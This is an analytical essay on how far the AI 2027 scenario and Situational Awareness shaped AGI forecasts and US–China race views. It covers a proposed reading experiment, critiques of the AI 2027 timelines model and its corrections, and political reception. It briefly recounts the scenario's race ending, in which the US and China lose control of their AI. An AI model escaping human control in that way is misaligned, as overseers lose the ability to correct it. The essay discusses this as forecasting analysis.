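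A second pair of texts should put AGI in 2045. A good reason to expect AGI early should change people's forecasts whether it comes in a story or an argument, so both dates are needed to measure how much the story form adds. Suppose the median forecast is 2033 among readers of the early story and 2041 among readers of the late one, a gap of eight years. If the medians for the two arguments are 2035 and 2039, a gap of four years, then telling the same case as a story has doubled its effect on forecasts.

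| Group | Text | AGI arrives in the text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Story | 2030 |
| B | Argument with the same claims as A | 2030 |
| C | Story | 2045 |
| D | Argument with the same claims as C | 2045 |
| E | Unrelated article of equal length | – |

Before and after reading, participants would give the probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2060. Comparing their answers would show whether reading changed the most likely period, the median, or only the chance of a very early date. The question needs one fixed definition of AGI, such as Aschenbrenner's, which is AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher. Separate questions about concern and psychological closeness would help researchers see whether a story frightens people without changing their forecasts. Researchers should also ask participants whether they have already read *AI 2027* or watched the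 video.

The trial would have to be much larger than Field's. Researchers need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. They need about 800 per group to detect that the gap between the stories is 0.2 standard deviations wider than the gap between the arguments. If forecasts before and after reading had a correlation of about 0.7, using the earlier forecasts as a baseline would cut this to about 400. Five groups of that size make 2,000 people, only slightly more than Ward's team recruited.

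Finding 2,000 AI experts would be harder. About one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and 22% of those dropped out by the end of the reading. At those rates, researchers would have to invite more than 25,000 experts, which is more than AI Impacts invited for its 2024 survey. They could start with the general public and programmers, and run a smaller version with experts, designed to detect only larger effects.

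Five minutes is too little time to read texts that people normally spend hours on. Half an hour would allow about 7,500 words, enough to explain how one step leads to the next. Some participants would quit, probably more of them in the argument groups, and excluding them would bias the comparison in favor of the text that lost more of its impatient readers. Everyone should therefore get the follow-up questions, including those who stopped on the first page. If a story persuades more people only because more of them finish it, that is still an effect of the story, but it is different from making the same evidence seem stronger.

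The researchers should ask for the same probabilities again after one month and after six, without reminding participants of their earlier answers. News about AI would change forecasts in the meantime, but it should affect all five groups about equally, so the differences between them would still show how much of each text's effect remained. At six months, participants should also write down the date they remember from the text and the probability the text gave for that date. Readers of the story may remember the year as well as readers of the argument but forget the probability, and only a delayed test would reveal that.

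## Did the stories persuade beyond their evidence?

Without such a trial, nobody can say how much of *AI 2027*'s influence came from its story rather than its evidence. Critics have instead examined the evidence, and they say *Situational Awareness* extends its trends too far. They also object to telling a forecast as a thriller.

The critics' best case is against the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Two outsiders found mistakes in one version of the model. After the AI Futures Project corrected them, Eli Lifland's median date in that version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. Almost a million people had visited the scenario's website before the corrected model appeared there.

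### A forecast told as a thriller

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He enjoyed reading it and mostly approves of its aim of getting people to act, but he thinks the storytelling hides gaps where readers needed an explanation.

One of Marcus's examples is Agent-2, which improves every day in the story because copies of it fill whole data centres with synthetic training data. He points out that companies can produce such data for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Nobody knows how to do the same for a question like what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. Agent-3 then depends on breakthroughs in memory that researchers have pursued for decades. Just when a reader might ask how OpenBrain built it, the scene moves to Washington, where the president has seen Agent-3 in a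 briefing and his advisers agree that AGI is near. Their agreement feels like confirmation, but it doesn't explain how Agent-3 became possible.

This describes the story well but is less fair to the whole project, which has supplements on how AI might speed up research and what goals it might develop. A steady trend can also be a reason to expect progress even if nobody knows which discovery will come next. But in that case the trend is the evidence, and the scenes in the data centre and the White House add nothing to it.

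Marcus's own arithmetic has a similar weakness. He supposes that the darker ending needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about one in 26 billion. If he had chosen 50%, the answer would have been one in 256. For simplicity, he treats the eight events as independent, but a superhuman coder would make several of the later ones more likely. His figure is also the probability of one complete story, not of AGI arriving on that schedule by any route.

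He is kinder about the timelines supplement, which he calls thoughtful, with a decent argument that superhuman coding might arrive by 2027. But he says it shows at most that this could happen, not that it will. The authors would agree, since none of them is known to have put the median for AGI as early as 2027. Their front page also calls the scenario "an impossible task" and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by someone who helped design the scenario and admits to bias, claims that the scenario tries to be compelling only if its claims are true. It is hard to see how a story could do that. A careful reader can use the supplements to catch an error in the model, but the error doesn't make the scenes any less gripping.

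Matt Reardon made a similar objection to the 80,000 Hours video, criticising it mainly for not making an argument. Its makers prefer stories they can attach technical points to over pure explainers, so they deliberately gave up some argument for the sake of the story.

Another critic listed caveats that the video should have put up front. The forecast depends on its authors' subjective guesses, so a viewer who doesn't share or trust those guesses has little reason to accept the conclusion. Credible critics also say the modelling choices largely determine the result, whatever data go in. This critic also thought the video implied that most experts agree with *AI 2027*, and cited a 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, in which 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale up to AGI.

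The survey shows how much disagreement there was, though it doesn't refute the scenario, which includes new methods as well as more computing power. Most viewers left before the experts who disagree appeared. The complaint about subjective guesses is more serious, because viewers can't allow for guesswork they don't know about.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The model relies mainly on METR's measurements of time horizons. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) start from the horizon in March 2025, when the best public model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. They then estimate how long the horizon must be for a superhuman coder and how quickly AI will reach that length. Jurkovic's threshold is a task that takes a person a month and a half, and Lifland's is one that takes ten years, though both give wide ranges around these figures.

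Lifland and Jurkovic expected the horizon's first doubling to take 4.5 months. They considered three possibilities for the doublings after that. Each might take as long as the one before ("exponential" growth), 10% less time ("superexponential"), or 10% more. Lifland gave these possibilities 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months, so twenty doublings take 39.5 months and forty take 44.3. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months without exceeding it. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever its starting length.

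The table compares this with a constant doubling time. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours, as the supplement does, and leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI's help with AI research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 36.9 months |
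| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 44.6 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 44.8 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's. This important disagreement adds more than two years to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

The last two rows show the objection that Peter Johnson raised on Reddit and LessWrong soon after *AI 2027* came out. In the AI Futures Project's summary, his complaint was that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI within a few years in the model. Johnson cut the AI's starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because more than half of the simulated futures didn't use the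 superexponential curve.

The project admitted that the curve was quick and dirty, but said nobody should apply it to a sloth, because the reasons for expecting acceleration only hold once AI can do fairly long tasks. It later argued more fully that if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, they must have been harder when it was less capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under that rule, which answers the sloth objection, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

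The forecast that starts from 15 minutes is still not secure, because the date when its curve becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each later one shrinks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the limit is 90 months when that percentage is 5% and 30 months when it is 15%. The original model allowed for first doublings from about 2.5 to 9 months, but it shrank each later doubling by exactly 10% in every superexponential run. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal called it "crazy" that such an influential number had no uncertainty. Lifland's updated model added some uncertainty to the percentage.

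### Reasons for the curve

titotal, a computational physicist, looked for evidence that would justify this particular curve and found very little. One argument in the supplement was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it really was, so it counted against the authors' conclusion. They agreed to delete it. METR's data did show faster doubling since 2024, but a few data points could reflect a lasting change or a one-time boost.

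titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements. Both had three adjustable numbers and matched the past about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other reached only a few months. With 11 data points to fit, the choice between them depended on the forecaster's judgment. titotal then drew six possible futures, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data, and they put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique so much that it said the section would have suited its own blog.

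In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in late 2025, Lifland concedes that the case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but he now thinks such growth deserved a probability above 45%. His main argument, which METR's researchers also make, is based on the definition of AGI. If an AI succeeds at least 80% of the time at everything expert humans can do, then no task is too long for it and its time horizon is infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must steepen beforehand.

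He also argues that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. A two-minute task might need one obscure fact, while a project lasting years mostly requires reusable skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that learns these skills could therefore advance from one-year to two-year tasks more easily than from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

titotal doubts that horizons would ever become infinite. Taken literally, an infinite horizon would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time, and titotal thinks people could accomplish a great deal in a merely enormous amount of it. The supplement itself had conceded that AI might never get there if its success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as people's does. The curve has odd consequences too. Near its end, AI would go from tasks that take 1,000 working years to ones that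 take 10,000 in about five weeks, with no help from AI in the research, because the model counts that separately. In five weeks a company could hardly gain much computing power or staff, so titotal asks what would cause the improvement.

Lifland's argument is convincing about the distant end of the trend but gives little indication of when the steepening begins, and a forecast for 2027 depends on an early start. His intuition, from his own coding projects, is that the steepening becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. Seven of the ten doublings between 15 minutes and Jurkovic's threshold come before one working week. If doubling times began to shorten only then, reaching the threshold would take about 44 months instead of 29, hardly sooner than with no acceleration.

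Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings of task length would be, then calculating how quickly they got easier. By his estimates, each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the one before as tasks grow from hours to weeks, and about 30% less as they grow from weeks to years. He concluded that the original curve was too aggressive for short tasks compared with long ones, but he kept its shape because he found nothing equally simple that fitted better. He called the estimates weak evidence.

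### Bugs and corrections

The clearest error was in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of AI research. Lifland estimated that AI made progress 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. He intended the figure to be 1.87 halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06. The code increased the total speed exponentially from 1.1 to 8.5, when it should have increased only the part added by AI, from 0.1 to 7.5.

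titotal discovered this by running the model backwards. In 2022 it showed research going at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had with no AI help, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. Fixing the bug delayed the median superhuman coder by about nine months.

The changes prompted by titotal and Johnson, along with a few small ones from the team, moved Lifland's median in this version of the model 27 months later. They lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each critic $500. Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that titotal's critique wouldn't significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

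The AI Futures Project disputes that any of this made the model "bad". It says large corrections are normal in a young field and can go either way. For example, Tom Davidson's earlier model, which inspired many of the project's choices, contained an error, and fixing it brings the median for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the work, but it also gives readers a reason to trust all such models less, because a single mistake can move the answer by a decade and there may be others that nobody has found yet.

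The corrected *AI 2027* model still supports the milder claim that readers should take 2027 seriously, but no longer supports the claim that 2027 is more likely than not. A 30% chance of a superhuman coder within three years would still be alarming. Later revisions were larger. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the model since *AI 2027* moved the team's median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, mostly because of better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research.

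By August 2026, the team was also using an alternative that relies less on the disputed curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduces a version that tracks how much AI speeds up coding instead of the length of the tasks it can complete. The team still expects some superexponential growth in that speedup, but says it matters much less because they are much less uncertain about how large a speedup corresponds to an automated coder.

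### The other method

Lifland and Jurkovic trusted their "benchmarks and gaps" forecast more than their time-horizon forecast. The AI Futures Project says that "benchmarks and gaps" influenced the team's views more, and that the team made the time-horizon version late in the process because it was easier to understand.

This method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR with numerical scores. The forecasters estimated when AI would match roughly the best human on it, then added the time AI would need to overcome each remaining difference between those tidy tasks and real work at an AI company. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, made its own estimates. These are the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

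| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

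Only the first row uses the time-horizon curve, so the team was right that this method depends on it less. In Lifland's column, that row contributes 18 of about 42 months. But the other rows are mostly estimates of how hard it will be to build something that doesn't exist yet, and these can vary a lot between forecasters. FutureSearch's estimate of how long AI would need to cope without tests and detailed instructions was three times Lifland's. Using the same method, Jurkovic got a median of 2027, Lifland 2028 and FutureSearch 2032.

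titotal considers this the worse of the two models in many ways. The supplement fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation doesn't use the result. It uses dates that the forecasters chose themselves. The curve also needs a maximum score, which they set at 2.0, above the best human level of about 1.5. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the curve showed AI already close to its limit.

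Lifland answers the second point well. METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so a curve that levels off at about half that can't be right, and it is better to estimate the maximum. He responds to the first point by saying that the forecasters adjusted the curve's result using other information, and he agrees that the supplement should have made this clearer. titotal had accused the team of leaving the adjusted dates out of the supplement, then found them in a table and apologised. Lifland also accepts that the team could plausibly have left out RE-Bench, because it was partly a leftover from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper.

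A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* objects more broadly that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so each time AI closes the known gaps, they discover new ones. Someone replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, but concedes that people once thought an AI that mastered chess would have to be an AGI. The last row of the table is meant to cover such surprises. Lifland allowed five and a half months for them, and FutureSearch allowed more than a year.

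Even a correct date for the superhuman coder wouldn't establish the rest of the story. The blogger Steve Newman pointed out that the supplement on what happens next estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take about a hundred years of ordinary research, and that AI would do it in a year or so. He cited Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. If AI can't accelerate 5% of the work, for example, the whole can never go more than 20 times faster. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck.

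The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argues that once AI is better than the best human at every part of research, no task will require people, so any bottleneck must be something else, such as computing power for experiments. Greenblatt thinks that bottleneck could be very important. But he estimates that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power about ten times as effectively as the median one, and that a superhuman researcher might extend that range by another factor of a hundred. This defence depends on extrapolating well beyond human ability, which is also the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's case for an intelligence explosion.

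### What readers could see

The *AI 2027* website displayed a graph of rising time horizons, with a curve that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland had drawn this simplified curve, and it was not output from the timelines model, though a reader could easily have assumed it was. Each doubling got 15% easier in his curve, compared with 10% in the model, and he didn't have time to replace it before the deadline. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo then shared versions of the graph and said that new AI models seemed to fit the prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was way too early to call.

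The team apologised, and later found that the curve also had a bug, so it didn't show what the caption described. In their defence, they say that the model's typical path to March 2027 rose more slowly during 2025 than the curve on the graph. New results would therefore have looked even better for a fast forecast if they had used the real model, so they probably didn't choose the curve to exaggerate their success. But readers still couldn't use the graph to judge how well the model fitted the data, because the model wasn't on it.

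The supplement gave the most detailed evidence behind the story, but its forecasts were later than the story's dates. Besides the results of both models, it included "all-things-considered" forecasts that allowed for politics, the economy and anything else the models left out. The median for a superhuman coder was 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, compared with March 2027 in the story. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains the FutureSearch forecast with reasons such as government intervention, an invasion of Taiwan, and AI companies putting other goals first. Readers who followed the link to the supplement would have found good reason to expect slower progress than the story describes.

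The supplement originally had no prominent statement that its forecasts relied on intuition. In the discussion below titotal's critique, Lifland wrote that he might add a disclaimer, but was hesitant because it might lead people outside the rationalist community, where such forecasts are common, to dismiss the work as useless. He added that his hesitation might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025, eight months after publication, the team added a disclaimer saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment and is highly uncertain.

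Lifland's candour is admirable, but his remark is some of the best evidence for the critics. He knew that a plain statement about the guesswork would make some readers less convinced, and he wasn't sure they should be less convinced. But he also says it hadn't occurred to him earlier to add a prominent disclaimer, perhaps because he assumed everyone knew that AGI forecasts require guesses, and this weakens the critics' charge. So does the summary graph at the top of the supplement, which showed three very different forecasts and should have made an attentive reader suspicious of any single date.

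Another participant in the discussion, who found the marketing somewhat misleading, drew a sharp distinction between evidence that smart people with a good forecasting record feel that 2027 is about right and evidence that straightforward trends point to 2027. This commenter had relied only on the forecasters' judgment, and so had little reason to change their estimate when the model turned out to have problems, whereas someone who had trusted the graphs should have changed theirs more.

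Some critics of the model disagreed with titotal's standards. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* defends using imperfect models, even though its writer had distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that every curve match past data, and objects to the word "bad" in the title. The objection about past data has some merit, because a forecaster who believes that progress sped up in 2024 will draw a line that misses the older points.

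### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

*Situational Awareness* has no simulation code to check, so its critics focus on the steps between its trends and its conclusions. Two months after it appeared, Kannegieter called these steps "leaps of faith". He accepts that researchers might eventually solve each problem, but thinks they will need new tools and more time than Aschenbrenner allows.

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler to turn growth in computation into growth in ability. A high-schooler can learn to drive and won't invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, but it got fewer than 10% of sums right once the numbers reached five digits. Its strengths and weaknesses were so unlike a person's that a single scale from preschooler to PhD could hide the abilities that mattered most for research.

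Some of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. To show that language models couldn't reason, he cited ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best AI score in July 2024 was 43% and the human average was 84%. In *Claude Opus 5*, the ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) reported that the model scored 97.5% on the same version of the test. Aschenbrenner had written that one should never bet against deep learning, and that advice proved right for ARC. This doesn't make his 2024 argument any stronger, because past successes don't show which obstacle will last. But Kannegieter was relying on past failures, which turned out to be an even worse guide.

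His objections about training data have held up better. Much expertise has never been written down, and some experts can't explain what they do. Aschenbrenner was encouraged by AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go partly by playing against itself. Kannegieter checked the talk Aschenbrenner cited and found that the speaker warned, within minutes, that most tasks for language models lack the clear measure of success that a game provides. Marcus made nearly the same point about Agent-2's synthetic data. Both points fit Wiblin's later explanation of why reasoning models disappointed outside mathematics and code.

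Kannegieter also accuses Aschenbrenner of admitting a problem and then ignoring it. Aschenbrenner concedes that the high-schooler comparison is flawed but still bases his forecast on it, and he answers his worry about data by saying that people at the companies are optimistic. In 165 pages he uses the word "hallucination" once, although an AI researcher that invents results and builds on them would be useless. The caveats come after headline claims such as "we will have built superintelligence" before the decade is out. Kannegieter adds that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund that would profit from the same thesis. That is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that any of them is false.

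The best reply to the high-schooler objection is Aschenbrenner's argument for spreading uncertainty over orders of magnitude, which doesn't depend on GPT-4 resembling a person of any age. But nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude AGI needs. A reader who thinks AGI requires a missing idea rather than more computation can accept every trend in the essay without accepting the date.

### Does openness answer the charge?

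The AI Futures Project's general defence is that it opened its work to criticism far more than most people who talk about AGI. It published its reasoning and code, paid people to find mistakes, and asked for bets and rival scenarios. Someone who says only that AGI is "coming soon" or "decades away" gives critics no code or detailed reasoning to check.

Much of this is true. titotal could criticise the model in such detail only because the team had released it, and Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. The bets were real but small. Diego Basch will win $100 if no AI has reached the superhuman-coder milestone by the end of 2028, and will pay $100 if one has. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* will turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. The team complained that most of the other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027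 or 2028, and that it could make only a limited number of bets on that question.

The invitation to disagree also drew responses. titotal entered a story called "Slopworld" in the scenario contest, but didn't claim it was a forecast. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Alexander's hope that *AI 2027* would be specific enough for people to call it totally wrong and write their own version. Lunt thought it was way off and wrote his own, after realising that he couldn't gloat at Christmas 2027 unless he had already published a prediction.

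This openness mostly helped people who read the supplements, and there is no sign that many did. The project reported its website visitors and the audience for one interview, but gave no separate figure for the supplements. Marcus called the timelines appendix "hidden", and even Alexander thought a lot of people had missed it. The timelines code is only about 300 lines long, yet the authors and their reviewers missed the nine-month error. A physicist working in his spare time caught it after the scenario had gone viral.

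titotal declined to offer a competing forecast, and the AI Futures Project saw this as a weakness. Kokotajlo and Lifland still considered theirs the best timelines model available, and challenged others to do better. titotal replied, in effect, that being the best of a poor group isn't enough. Precise yearly forecasts of something so uncertain will make people overconfident, and titotal had seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027*.

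Lifland answers that people can't avoid making such decisions. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, even if she refuses to put a number on it, because the degree costs a lot now and pays off over decades. If she ignores the question, she is assuming that AGI is far away. He suggests that she might instead estimate, say, a 10% chance that AGI arrives while she is studying and she regrets enrolling, and decide that this is low enough to go anyway.

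Both sides recommend plans that would still work if the predicted date were badly wrong. titotal is concerned with people who give up too much because they expect AGI by 2027, and the AI Futures Project with people who are sure it won't come so soon. The law student's plan would still make sense after the model's corrections, because it never depended on a precise estimate. A student who dropped out because a superhuman coder seemed more likely than not by the end of 2027 would have lost her reason for leaving within weeks, when the estimate fell from 55% to 30%.

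## Did the essays change views about a race with China?

titotal's corrections moved a date, but they didn't touch the other half of both texts, which is about China. Someone can expect AGI in 2027 and want a treaty, or expect it in 2045 and want the United States to get there first. Views about the race therefore need evidence of their own, and there is very little of it. American politicians were worried about losing an AI race years before either text came out. Peter McCluskey is the only reader who attaches a number to a change. The two best-known cases are JD Vance, who says he read Kokotajlo's paper, and a congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. Both suggest that such ideas had reached Washington, but neither shows that a text changed anyone's mind.

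### Same race, different lessons

Aschenbrenner rejects a simple pause and wants America far enough ahead to slow down near the end. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Semafor summed up as "Humanity doesn't make it," the United States and China keep racing and lose control of the AI they have built.

The two essays describe much the same rivalry and differ mainly on what the winner gets. Aschenbrenner argues that a democracy that builds superintelligence first can protect itself and its allies. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, it hardly matters which country is ahead, because neither controls its AI.

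Readers don't always draw the lesson the plot suggests. McCluskey accepted much of Aschenbrenner's description, but it made him more afraid of an arms race, which accounts for most of the small rise in his estimate of catastrophe. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten cited *AI 2027* as a reason for the United States to keep moving forward on AI if China is following closely. The commenter seems to have accepted the scenario's account of how close the race could be but disregarded how it could end. An earlier comment in the same discussion argued that a mutual pause would help China catch up unless it also covered chip factories and research on making chips.

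People in AI safety have repeated a rumour that several leaders of policy organisations basically agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. One person who repeated it thought it was about 50% likely to be true, and had also heard that many people in those circles had been hawkish for years. If both rumours are right, his essays expressed a view these leaders already held.

### Washington was already racing

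Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that regulation could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for much more military spending on AI. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, 20 months before Aschenbrenner published his essays.

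Aschenbrenner wasn't the first to link the race with China to AGI either. After ChatGPT's release, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Transformer describes *Situational Awareness* as one widely read statement of this argument, alongside an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and doesn't credit it with originating the argument.

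Trump's officials still talked about a race with China, but much less about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's head of AI policy, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. An official can be fully committed to beating China while rejecting the central forecast of both essays, so politicians who talk about an AI race were not necessarily persuaded by Aschenbrenner.

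### The Manhattan Project recommendation

In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticised the proposal the day the report came out for relying on thin evidence.

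The commission's recommendation clearly resembles Aschenbrenner's chapter on a government AGI project, and some people in AI safety immediately blamed him and their own movement. One said they had spent the day crying about it, and pointed out that many important people had read the essays and that Aschenbrenner had promoted them hard. Another thought it might have mattered more that Ivanka Trump had shared them online. But they were outsiders guessing from the timing. No commissioner or staff member appears to have said publicly that Aschenbrenner influenced the recommendation.

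The Manhattan Project comparison was in use before either essay appeared, so its use doesn't show whether the essays changed views about a race with China. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch.

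The commission also defined AGI differently. Its version would match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. His AGI only has to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The difference is slight evidence that the commission didn't take its plan directly from him, since someone who copied the plan could easily have copied the definition too. The commissioners may still have read him and taken their definition from somewhere else. A draft of the recommendation from before June 2024, or an account from someone who helped write it, would be much better evidence than anything now public.

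### What Vance said

In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance told an international summit in Paris that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). The speech gives a rough idea of his public position before he could have read the published scenario.

Three months later, Vance gave an interview in Rome to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had just had Kokotajlo on his podcast (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Vance hadn't listened to that episode, but he told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). He almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, though he didn't name it.

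Most of what Vance says about AI in the interview doesn't sound like *AI 2027*, and he didn't adopt its timeline. Douthat asks how likely it is that AI will cause a profound economic revolution while Trump and Vance are in office. Vance answers that new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. He says there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, and he expects truck drivers to get more sleep and better pay. When Douthat remarks that this is a slow pace of change compared with other people's predictions, Vance agrees.

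His worries are mostly about how people treat each other. He worries that young men and women have stopped dating, and fears that millions of teenagers will prefer chatbots designed to hold their attention over other people, who have needs of their own. He also worries that AI could destroy cybersecurity, so that nobody's bank account is safe, or disrupt communications in space. The fear of hacking fits the scenario, but many people who hadn't read it had the same fear.

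Then Douthat asks whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance says he doesn't know, because if America pauses and the People's Republic of China doesn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He then says he hopes the Pope will provide the moral leadership that the American government isn't equipped to give.

Readers of the interview disagreed about Vance's answer. One thought that if *AI 2027* was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it had failed completely, because Vance still thought a pause might hurt America in a race. Another called this uncharitable, arguing that American officials had wanted to beat China at every new technology for more than a decade, so getting a vice-president not to dismiss the idea immediately was a big accomplishment.

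The second reader is right about how low the starting point was, but that makes Vance's answer encouraging only if *AI 2027* caused it. Douthat raised the subject of pausing, and it would have been strange for Vance to rule out any response to an out-of-control AI. Comparing the interview with his Paris speech doesn't help much either, since he would emphasize different things in a prepared speech to foreign governments and a conversation about faith. The interview shows that Vance knew the text, but to show that it changed his mind, we would need his answer to the same question from before he read it, or his own statement that it did.

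His objection was to one country pausing alone. Douthat didn't ask him about a pause that both countries could verify, which is the subject of Kokotajlo's next scenario.

### Can describing a race start one?

A forecast of a race can affect whether the race happens. If American officials read that China is sprinting towards AGI, they have a reason to sprint too, and Chinese officials who see them doing so have a reason to do the same. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Transformer's reporter on a study of the race narrative, calls the idea of a race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, makes a similar complaint about both essays. In the notes to the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China #3* (September 2026), *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* appear as scenarios that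 "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help to bring it about by getting people to believe in it.

A small example shows when this would work. Suppose the United States has to choose between restraint and racing without knowing what China will do, and values the four possible results like this (the numbers are invented):

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 | 0 |
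| US races | 6 | 2 |

If American officials think there is a 50% chance that China will hold back, restraint is worth 5 on average and racing is worth 4, so they should hold back. If an essay lowers their estimate to 25%, restraint is worth 2.5 and racing is worth 3, so they should race. Racing becomes the better choice once their estimate falls below one in three. China may be making the same calculation about the United States, in which case both countries can end up racing even though neither wanted to.

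If racing while China holds back is worth 12 instead of 6, racing is better by 2 points whatever the officials believe about China, so no essay about Chinese intentions can change their best choice. Aschenbrenner's view is close to this, because he thinks either country could gain a decisive advantage by breaking a treaty. If he is right about that advantage, he can't be blamed for starting the race. The self-fulfilling objection is strongest if he is wrong and was believed by officials who would have been better off with restraint.

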